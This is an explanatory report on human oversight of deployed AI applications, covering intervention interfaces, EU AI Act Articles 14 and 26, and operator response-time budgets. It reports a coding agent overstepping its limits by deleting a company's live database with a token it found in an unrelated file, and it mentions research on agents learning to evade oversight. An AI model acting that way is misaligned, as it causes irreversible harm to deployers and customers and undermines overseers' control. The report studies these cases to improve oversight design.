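# Human oversight of deployed AI applications: intervention interfaces and timely override

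## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI application?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches an AI system while it is in use and steps in when it goes wrong. Many laws and company policies now require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and much of what they learned also applies to software that reads medical scans or ranks job applicants.

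A patient who has hit his head arrives at a hospital emergency department at night and has a CT scan, a series of X-ray images through the skull. Before any doctor looks at the images, software searches them for bleeding, highlights a suspect region, estimates the probability of a bleed and moves the scan up the queue. The radiologist compares the region with the patient's earlier images and concludes that it shows a harmless calcium deposit. She deletes the software's finding and signs a report of no bleeding.

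The software here is an AI application, meaning an AI system at work on a particular task. The underlying model could serve other tasks too. An AI agent is an application that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. The company that built the software and sells it is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The radiologist is the operator, whose job includes watching the application and intervening in it. Research papers often call this person the "overseer". She monitors the application when she checks the highlighted region and intervenes when she deletes the finding. An intervention is any act by which an operator changes what the application does, whether by refusing, correcting, pausing, taking over, stopping or reversing. Deleting the finding is also an override, because her decision replaces the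 application's output.

### Before, during or after

An operator can intervene at three moments. Approval comes before an action. The application proposes the action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. The radiologist's signature works this way, and so does an AI agent's approval prompt, which holds an action until someone allows or refuses it. Interruption comes during the action, as when a passenger presses the stop button of a driverless car. Reversal comes afterwards, as when a bank's software refuses a credit card with immediate effect and an employee overturns the refusal after the customer complains.

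These differ most in what happens if the operator does nothing. When an action needs approval, it doesn't take place, which is usually safe, but not when a patient has a brain haemorrhage and the report is waiting for a signature. With interruption, the action continues unless the operator notices the fault and reacts. Reversal helps only if the harm can be undone. The bank can apologise and issue the card a week late, but a hospital that discovers a missed haemorrhage at next month's audit can't undo the harm to the patient.

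Much writing on oversight describes a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", where the loop is a cycle of decisions. "In the loop" goes back at least to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave a common modern reading of both phrases. "In the loop" means that a human approves the output, and "on the loop" means that a human monitors the process and can intervene. The first phrase therefore matches approval and the second interruption. Reversal has no loop phrase, and Lauber-Rönsberg lists it separately as a human examination after someone contests a decision.

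The European Commission's expert group on AI used the term differently, defining human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted by the law firm Kramer Levin in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A capability to intervene is weaker than a duty to approve, so under this definition a machine that runs by itself might well count as having a human in the loop if an attentive operator next to it has a stop button.

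DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop the phrases altogether. In *The End of the Loop*, he argues that a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes the steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. The radiologist's place is just as ambiguous with the hospital software. She is in the loop for the diagnosis, because she approves every finding. For the queue she is at best on the loop, because the software reorders it before she has approved anything, and a scan that it wrongly ranks as normal waits at the bottom.

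DiNapoli's other complaint, which matters more here, is that the loop phrases set no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. They indicate roughly when a person acts, but not whether the action is useful. Someone who signs every report unread is still in the loop. DiNapoli is writing about military targeting, but his complaint isn't specific to weapons.

### Layers of oversight

The Dagstuhl seminar also led to a general framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, the nurse who happens to spot an odd report doesn't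 count, since nobody assigned her to look for one or trained her to do it. Mitigation only has to be sufficient because some risk will remain. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe.

The framework has two main layers. The inner one, the task layer, includes the job of finding a haemorrhage in time, the software, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own task, people and organisation, and sometimes its own technology, such as a program that flags probable misdiagnoses. People in the oversight layer use information from the task layer to monitor it, assess the risk and decide what to do. They then intervene in the task layer and watch what follows. Gaube and colleagues are describing roles, and one person can fill several. The radiologist belongs to the task layer when she uses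 the software to read a scan, and she is also doing oversight when she rejects its finding.

She can't see everything from her chair, though, so Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer again, into at least three. In their worked example of the head scan the division looks roughly like this:

| Oversight layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who writes the report | The software's output on each scan | Override or ignore it, seek a second opinion, alert other teams |
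| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after updates | Retrain the model, redesign the interface, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audits, adverse-event notices, patient claims | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the software begins to miss small bleeds in its images. Each radiologist sees what looks like an isolated error. Someone has to compare many cases to see the pattern, and someone with authority over the whole deployment has to act on it. But a monthly review comes too late to help a patient who is being scanned tonight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in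 the EU's own institutions, likewise concentrates on real-time oversight because the operator can still act before an output takes effect.

Researchers disagree about which tasks count as oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer may monitor system performance or make engineering decisions, but they don't count those tasks as oversight. Gaube and colleagues do count much of that work, as part of their systemic layer. The broader definition is useful to a hospital deciding whom to appoint, but judging whether a particular person could have stopped a particular harm calls for the narrower one.

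Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, listed here from easiest to hardest. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the application fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads a scan unaided if the images never reach the software's server. The transfer of direct control itself is called takeover. The second is error detection, in which the software runs normally but gives a wrong answer, and the radiologist must notice without an alarm. The third is synergy, in which she rejects the wrong findings and keeps the right ones well enough that she and the software together outperform either working separately. Overriding a correct finding adds a new risk. Sterz and colleagues note that critics see little evidence that people and AI systems can reliably combine in this way.

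Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the head scan. In the hiring case, this exposed a weakness, because each of the two designated overseers might leave the job to the other. This is some evidence that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan. But the researchers completed the templates themselves, as exercises in description, and have not yet shown that harms become rarer, which is the test in their own definition.

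### What the operator needs

A hospital can fill in every box of such a template and still appoint someone who cannot do the job. Sterz and colleagues instead define effective oversight by what the person needs in order to avert a risk. An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (some action available to them would avert the risk), self-control (they are able to carry out that action), epistemic access (they know that the risk is there and which action would help) and fitting intentions (they want to help).

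Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The radiologist lacks it if the software sends its finding straight to the emergency doctors while her correction goes into a field that nobody opens. The patient still gets the wrong treatment, even though she saw the error and recorded it. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and their own examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. The amount of power an overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, whereas with software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report the problem to the provider.

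Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. For example, software that checks scans for bleeding can do badly on patients who have had surgery. If nobody has told the radiologist this, she may trust a "no bleeding" result for such a patient when she should doubt it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge or an account of every detail of the model.

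In the ninth hour of a night shift, the same radiologist still has a working override and knows the software's weak points, but her attention drifts from the image before she has finished checking it. She lacks self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as being able to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Speed alone does not remove it, so a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure someone, still counts as self-controlled.

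The last condition, fitting intentions, fails when the operator doesn't want to reduce the risk, or wants something else more. A department that rewards radiologists for the number of reports per hour gives them a reason to approve whatever the software proposes. Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and in theory they had the power and the understanding to override them. But according to the EDPS, management's targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions,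 but suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

The EDPS adopts these conditions, except that it replaces self-control with agency and stresses that operators must be able to override without fearing consequences from their employer. A rested, attentive radiologist whose superior punishes overrides might meet the third condition as Sterz and colleagues wrote it but would fail the EDPS's version.

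Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also, on a common philosophical account, what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore compress their definition into a formula: effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This has a practical edge. If the radiologist had no power to prevent a missed bleed, or no way of knowing about it, then blaming her is a mistake, whatever her job title. People in the role seem to sense as much. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. (That is a result about how responsible people feel. It leaves open whether a meaningful choice makes them any better at preventing crashes.)

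A weakness of the definition is its vagueness about how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat knowledge as sufficient when the person knows enough to achieve their objectives, so it may only become clear whether the radiologist had epistemic access after she has caught or missed the bleed. They argue that the vagueness is justified because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they regard effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but it makes the four conditions better for finding out what an arrangement lacks than for certifying that it works.

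### Automation bias and nominal oversight

Even a well-placed operator may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when the machine performs well. A radiologist who has seen the software get four hundred scans right has a rational motive to check the next one less carefully. Expertise does not reliably prevent this. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person formally made it.

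With automation bias, the operator could have checked the AI's output but didn't. In nominal oversight, the operator is formally in charge but lacks the information, time, authority or means to change the outcome, so even a determined operator would achieve little. Gaube and colleagues call this oversight symbolic and warn that it creates an illusion of control and can make the operator a scapegoat for the designers' or organisation's failures.

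According to the EDPS, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

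## What does the law require of the interface and the operator?

Two articles of the EU's AI Act address gaps like the one in Poland, between a formal right to override and a real chance to do so. Article 14 covers what a provider must design into a high-risk system before selling it, and Article 26 covers the people the deployer assigns to oversee it. The Act uses "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers, and calls the person at the screen a "natural person" with an oversight assignment. An amendment in July 2026 postponed both articles to December 2027 at the earliest, so neither binds anyone yet.

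### What the provider must build

The first of five paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the general duty. Providers must design a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively during the period in which it is in use. The paragraph doesn't list the tools. It also doesn't make clear whether the period of use means the minutes in which the software handles one scan or the years in which a hospital runs it. A monthly review would be enough only if it means the years.

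Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from normal use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an emergency doctor acting on the software's flag before the radiologist has looked at it. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. So a provider can't ship a poor detector and rely on the radiologist to catch its mistakes.

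Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds some measures into the product, where technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. A button that deletes a finding is built in, while a rule that a radiologist must read every flagged scan within the hour is left to the hospital. The provider must identify both types of measure before the product goes on sale, and it may use either type alone or both together. This gives it considerable room to address a design problem through instructions in the manual instead of changing the product.

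Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. It lists five things that the operator must be able to do, and the provider must deliver the system in a way that makes them possible:

| The operator must be able to | With the head-scan software | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it does badly after surgery, and notice when it has stopped analysing images | Interface and training |
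| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she tends to check less after a long run of correct results | Training |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know what a displayed probability of 80% refers to | Interface and training |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Delete the finding, or read the scan unaided | Interface and the hospital's permission |
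| (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Switch off the sorting, so that scans return to order of arrival | Interface |

The stop control in (e) must halt the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing further harm. This is easy for the scan queue, but stopping a machine that is moving or keeping someone alive may itself be dangerous, in which case the provider has to design a safe state before it can offer a useful stop button.

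All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a simple ranking tool needs no stop button. Item (b) requires only that the operator be able to stay aware of automation bias, not that they be able to resist it, and the mammogram experiment with radiologists gives little reason to expect that a warning would be enough.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have each verified it separately. This is the only place where Article 14 fixes the form of oversight, by specifying how many people must check and when. But the two-person rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU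 or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures, so a measure the provider leaves to the hospital becomes the hospital's legal duty. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

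Roughly, the provider is responsible for displays, explanations and controls, while the deployer is responsible for the person overseeing the system and that person's standing in the organisation. This division is weak at the override, because a provider can build a good override button but has no say over whether a manager punishes people for pressing it. In the two articles, only the word "authority" in Article 26 covers that situation. A deployer who forbade overrides, as some Polish offices did, would find it hard to show that staff had authority.

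Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, the two articles best cover causal power and epistemic access. They cover self-control much less. Article 26 mentions support, but neither article limits working hours, caseloads or the number of systems one person may watch, and Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Neither article mentions fitting intentions. A hospital could assign oversight to a trained, authorised radiologist, pay her by the number of reports and still comply with the wording.

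### What the text leaves open

Neither article sets a response time. A stop control that works in a tenth of a second and one that takes ten minutes both fit the wording of paragraph 4. Only the general requirement that measures be commensurate with the risk could rule out the slower one, and it includes no method for working out how fast a control must be. In Article 26, "without undue delay" applies to informing the provider and the authorities, which may happen long after the harm.

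Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't say how a provider would demonstrate this. Under Article 15, a provider must declare in the instructions how accurate the system is and by which metrics, but not how often a radiologist using the system catches its errors or overrides it when it was right. A regulator could try to derive a test of effective oversight from the Act's general rules on risk management and testing, but a provider who lists five features against five abilities could at least argue that it has complied.

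Some of this vagueness is defensible, because Article 14 has to cover exam grading, border checks and heart monitors, and no single time limit would suit all three. But a hospital can't tell from the article whether its oversight arrangement is lawful.

### When the duties apply, and to what

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates but left the wording of both articles alone. It is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Its recitals attribute the change to delays with standards and national authorities.

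The new date depends on how a system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI in those products is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it and an outside body must assess the product. Annex I has two sections, and for products in Section B almost none of the AI Act applies directly. For the applications that matter here, the result looks like this:

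| Application | Position under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other Annex III uses | Articles 14 and 26 apply | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical software that an outside body must assess | Both apply, unless the Commission limits duties that medical law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robots and other machinery | Machinery law is to include equivalent design requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
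| Cars and aircraft | Neither applies directly; lawmakers must take Article 14 into account in the sector's own rules | Depends on those rules |
| Automated trading | On neither list | None |
| Weapons | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively military | None |

The machinery row is new because the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The amendment also told the Commission to write the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law, but the list of provisions to carry over doesn't include Article 26. The maker of a factory robot will therefore have to give the operator a workable stop control, but the AI Act's duty to assign a competent person with authority to oversee the robot will no longer apply. That duty will have to come from workplace-safety law.

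A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private deployers have no such deadline. A bank could in principle run a 2027 credit-scoring system, with whatever override it has, well into the 2030s. How often this happens will depend on whether regulators treat ordinary retraining as a significant design change.

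The rules already in force are weaker. Article 4, on AI literacy, has covered all AI systems since February 2025. As amended, it requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Data protection law separately gives people some rights against fully automated decisions.

### The European standard on human oversight

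EU product law usually leaves technical detail to standards, so standards could still provide the numbers and tests missing from Article 14. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so in practice many companies will treat the standard as the law.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A year later, only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

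The standard on human oversight is at the public draft stage. It was originally planned as part of a document that also covered logging and transparency. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, still referred to that combined draft in its practical guideline on oversight, which it wrote for use until the standard is ready. Oversight is now a separate part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October.

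The draft's table of contents, which DIN has also published, goes well beyond Article 14. A clause headed "Reaction timeframe" comes directly after the identification of risk scenarios, which suggests the provider will have to work out a time for each scenario. That would make more sense than one figure for every product. Another clause deals with cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, a possibility that Article 14 never mentions. Others cover overload, testing for automation bias, and separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. For biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

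The draft also sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. If retrospective review stays in the final text, the drafters have taken the looser reading of "in use", under which a later check can count as oversight. That would be reasonable only for decisions that someone can still reverse.

A clause on testing for automation bias would be the closest thing so far to a legal test of whether oversight works. It would be voluntary, since a provider may show compliance in some other way, and the wording can change before final publication. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, so a hospital, which now has no final document to consult, may eventually have two.

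### AI agents that act in many steps

Article 14 suits software that produces one output for one person to accept or reject, but an AI agent may take forty actions before anyone looks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to apply the Act to such systems. It first notes that the Act does not legally define an agent. An agent is simply an AI system, and the duties that apply to it depend on where it works, what external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

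A recruitment agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is therefore high-risk and falls under Article 14. A coding agent that changes a company's live database generally is not high-risk, however much damage it can do, and in their mapping it mainly triggers transparency and cybersecurity rules. So EU law does not require a stop button or an operator for many of the agents that companies use.

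A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If a company sets a general office agent to rank job applicants, it has given the agent a high-risk purpose, and Article 25 of the Act makes the company the provider. The company must then meet all the requirements of Article 14, including a stop control for a product it didn't build. The amended Article 25 obliges the original provider to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. I expect many terms of service to include this restriction.

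Adding human oversight doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not yet final, but the law firm Arthur Cox reads them as clear on this point. Human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or the area in which it works, so it doesn't affect classification. A recruitment agent that needs human approval before every rejection is still high-risk, and oversight is one of the requirements it must meet.

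It is less clear whether Article 14 requires such a prompt. Suppose the agent works through 300 applications overnight, books interviews and emails the rejections. On a strict reading, each email is an output that the operator must be able to override "in any particular situation", which is hardly possible if nobody sees it until morning. On a looser reading, it is enough that someone can watch the agent, stop it and reverse its decisions the next day. The looser reading fits the text better, because the Act requires approval before action only for biometric identification, and the measures Article 14 otherwise requires depend on what is proportionate. But the level of autonomy is one of the factors in deciding what is proportionate, so a provider that lets an agent run unattended for hours should have to offer more than a stop button.

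Nannini and colleagues see two further problems. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, may learn to evade oversight that gets in the way of those results. An agent that adapts as it works may also drift, behaving differently in June from the version the provider assessed in January. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. This bears directly on item (a) in paragraph 4, because an operator can hardly understand a system's limits when those limits change and nobody records how.

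According to the same paper, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. The July amendment added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that shows which kinds of system a certification body is competent to assess.

### South Korea

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*), so its oversight duty binds companies almost two years before the EU's. The duty applies to "high-impact" AI, roughly the counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), companies must have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, a plan to protect users, and documentation of the steps taken to make the system safe.

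The statute covers this in one item of a list. It has no counterpart to the EU's five abilities, doesn't mention automation bias and doesn't require a two-person check. It also sets no response time or test of effectiveness. Companies have to look for the practical detail in official guidance, some of which a government agency published on the day the law took effect.

The larger difference is who carries the duty. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, it falls on businesses that provide high-impact AI or build it into their own products and services. In a later overview, the firm explains that the law treats those who merely receive an AI product or service as users and doesn't cover them. A bank that runs its own AI loan screening is covered. A hospital that buys finished scan software looks more like a user. If so, the Korean law requires the vendor to provide for human supervision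 but doesn't require the hospital to assign anyone competent to do it.

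## How much time does an operator have before harm cannot be undone?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor South Korea's law sets a response time, so whoever designs the oversight has to work one out based on the harm.

The calculation starts from the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent a harm or fully reverse it. Suppose an oil tank is filling too fast and will overflow at 14:10. The overflow is the point of no return. The time budget is the time between the first visible sign of the fault and that moment, so if an alarm sounds at 14:00, the budget is ten minutes. An operator can intervene in time only if

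*time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time to take effect < time budget*

Say the operator notices the alarm after one minute, spends four minutes working out which valve to close and needs another minute to reach the control. The valve takes two minutes to shut, so the whole response takes eight minutes and the tank doesn't overflow. If the alarm had sounded at 14:03, the same response would have been a minute too late.

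An operator's time to respond starts when a sign of the fault becomes visible, which may be long after the fault occurs or never. At the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, a level sensor failed, so a tank's high-level alarm never reached the operator, who could not have responded to it however fast they were. A separate safety switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

### Process safety time

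Chemical and oil companies already make this calculation. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives the standard definition: the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The operator gets only part of this time. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* covers the part between the alarm and the moment by which someone must act to prevent the consequences, which corresponds to the time budget minus the time the equipment needs to take effect.

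*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) calculates how long an operator has to respond by dividing the difference between the alarm value and the equipment's design limit by the rate of change. It then checks the answer in a simulation, because real processes rarely change at a steady rate. In one of its cases, a gas compressor at a chemical plant had an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 8°C a minute (an illustrative rate, not the paper's), the operator would have five minutes. Setting the alarm at 70°C would add a little over a minute but probably cause more false alarms.

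The engineers worked through three such faults at the plant: the overheating compressor, rising pressure in a column and a falling liquid level. In all three, the operator would have well under the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as a minimum when safety depends on a person answering an alarm. The engineers concluded that an alarm would not be an effective layer of protection for any of them. This result was useful because they had it at the design stage, before anyone had to rely on the alarm.

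AI applications rarely have a gauge with a known limit. For example, no gauge shows how fast a wrongly ranked scan is harming a patient. But the deployer of an AI agent can at least list the actions the agent's permissions allow and ask how long after each one it could still be undone.

### The first half hour at a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators are stricter, and at first they do not rely on the operator. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that if a fault can become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and do their job without human help. The 30 minutes start when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. Operators have that time to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response before the plant's safety case may ordinarily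 rely on anything they do. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR quotes, suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

The 30 minutes are a design rule, and ONR itself points out that they don't measure how long operators need. The rule is based on the reasoning that people make most mistakes right after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. According to *Item B-17* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The staff called the uncertainties very large. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without any new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators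 and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

Under ONR's rule, operators may still start a safety system by hand during the half hour, or try to repair one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the operator can override or stop the system. A stop control can satisfy both rules if it halts the AI application but not its automated guards, which are software that blocks, holds or limits the application's actions without waiting for a person. A single button that switches off both the application and its guards would break ONR's rule.

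ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who already controls the load, can immediately recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping. Few people who oversee AI are in that position. Someone who wasn't watching while an agent changed forty files must first find out what it did, and stopping the agent halfway may leave the files in a worse state.

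The burden of proof in nuclear practice carries over to AI applications, even though a half-hour requirement would be unreasonable for software that declines credit cards. The designer has to show that a person can respond in time, and until then the design shouldn't depend on it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Jer Crane, the company's founder, the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and that volume held the live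 database. The agent did this with a single command, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

Even if the agent had displayed the command as it sent it, a person would have had nine seconds to read it, realise that the long identifier in it belonged to the live volume and press stop. Stopping the agent probably wouldn't have helped, because the request had already reached Railway, whose API (the interface through which other programs send it commands) carried out deletions immediately.

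An approval prompt could have prevented the deletion if the person answering it had understood the command. Narrower permissions could also have prevented it. The token gave access to everything in the account, but one restricted to the test environment should have kept the agent away from the live data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process didn't make the safer options obvious.

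The third possible protection was a separate backup, and the first reports about it were wrong. Railway's deletion had made every recent backup look unavailable, so Crane believed he had lost them all. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery.

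The deletion turned out to be reversible, but some of the harm was not. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, and PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup during the two-day recovery. Meanwhile, people arrived to pick up rental cars and staff couldn't find their bookings. Restoring the data later couldn't help customers who needed their bookings that day. An operator can therefore have different amounts of time to prevent different kinds of harm from the same action, and a backup may help with only some of those harms.

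PocketOS also couldn't reverse the deletion itself and had to wait for Railway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns both halting an agent and undoing its effects to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts. That seems right, but a deployer's reversal time may then depend on how quickly another company's support team responds.

Railway's dashboard had long delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API now get the same delay. This extended the time before a deletion became irreversible from nine seconds to two days, without relying on faster people or more careful models. Abdelwahab generally advises putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". Someone still has to notice in time, and a 48-hour window starting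 on Friday 24 April would have closed on Sunday afternoon.

### Why an average response time misleads

If the time budget is 60 seconds, a median response time of 30 seconds in tests does not leave a comfortable margin, because a few people take several minutes to respond. Response times are lopsided in this way because they can be very long but cannot fall below zero. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, often describes this shape well.

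Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 seconds and a sigma of 0.8, where sigma is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time. The 60-second limit is then ln(60/30)/0.8 = 0.87 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so about 19% of responses are too late, even though the mean is only 41 seconds. The 99th percentile is about 193 seconds, so an organisation that can tolerate only one late response in a hundred needs more than three times the 60 seconds it has.

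These figures are invented, but the shape is realistic. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, put 24 crews from three US utilities through ten malfunctions in a control-room simulator. They measured the time from the first cue, usually an alarm, to the first significant corrective action. None of the ten sets of times differed significantly from a lognormal distribution, although with so few crews only a large difference would have shown up. Four of the ten:

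| Malfunction | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 7 s | 56 s | 8 |
| Feedwater pump failure | 10 s | 54 s | 5 |
| Steam relief valve failure | 89 s | 349 s | 4 |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 386 s | 2 |

Across all ten malfunctions, the 95th percentile was roughly two to eight times the median. In the invented example, it is a little under four times the median.

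The crews were no slower with the more severe malfunctions. Their speed seemed to depend more on how clear the cue was and how simple the response was. The loss of vacuum first appeared as a slight fall in a digital reading of the generator's output. Someone had to walk to a panel at the back to confirm the valve failure. In another exercise, the controller for the reactor's water supply failed. The median response took 12 seconds, but eight crews didn't control the water level in time, and the reactor shut down automatically.

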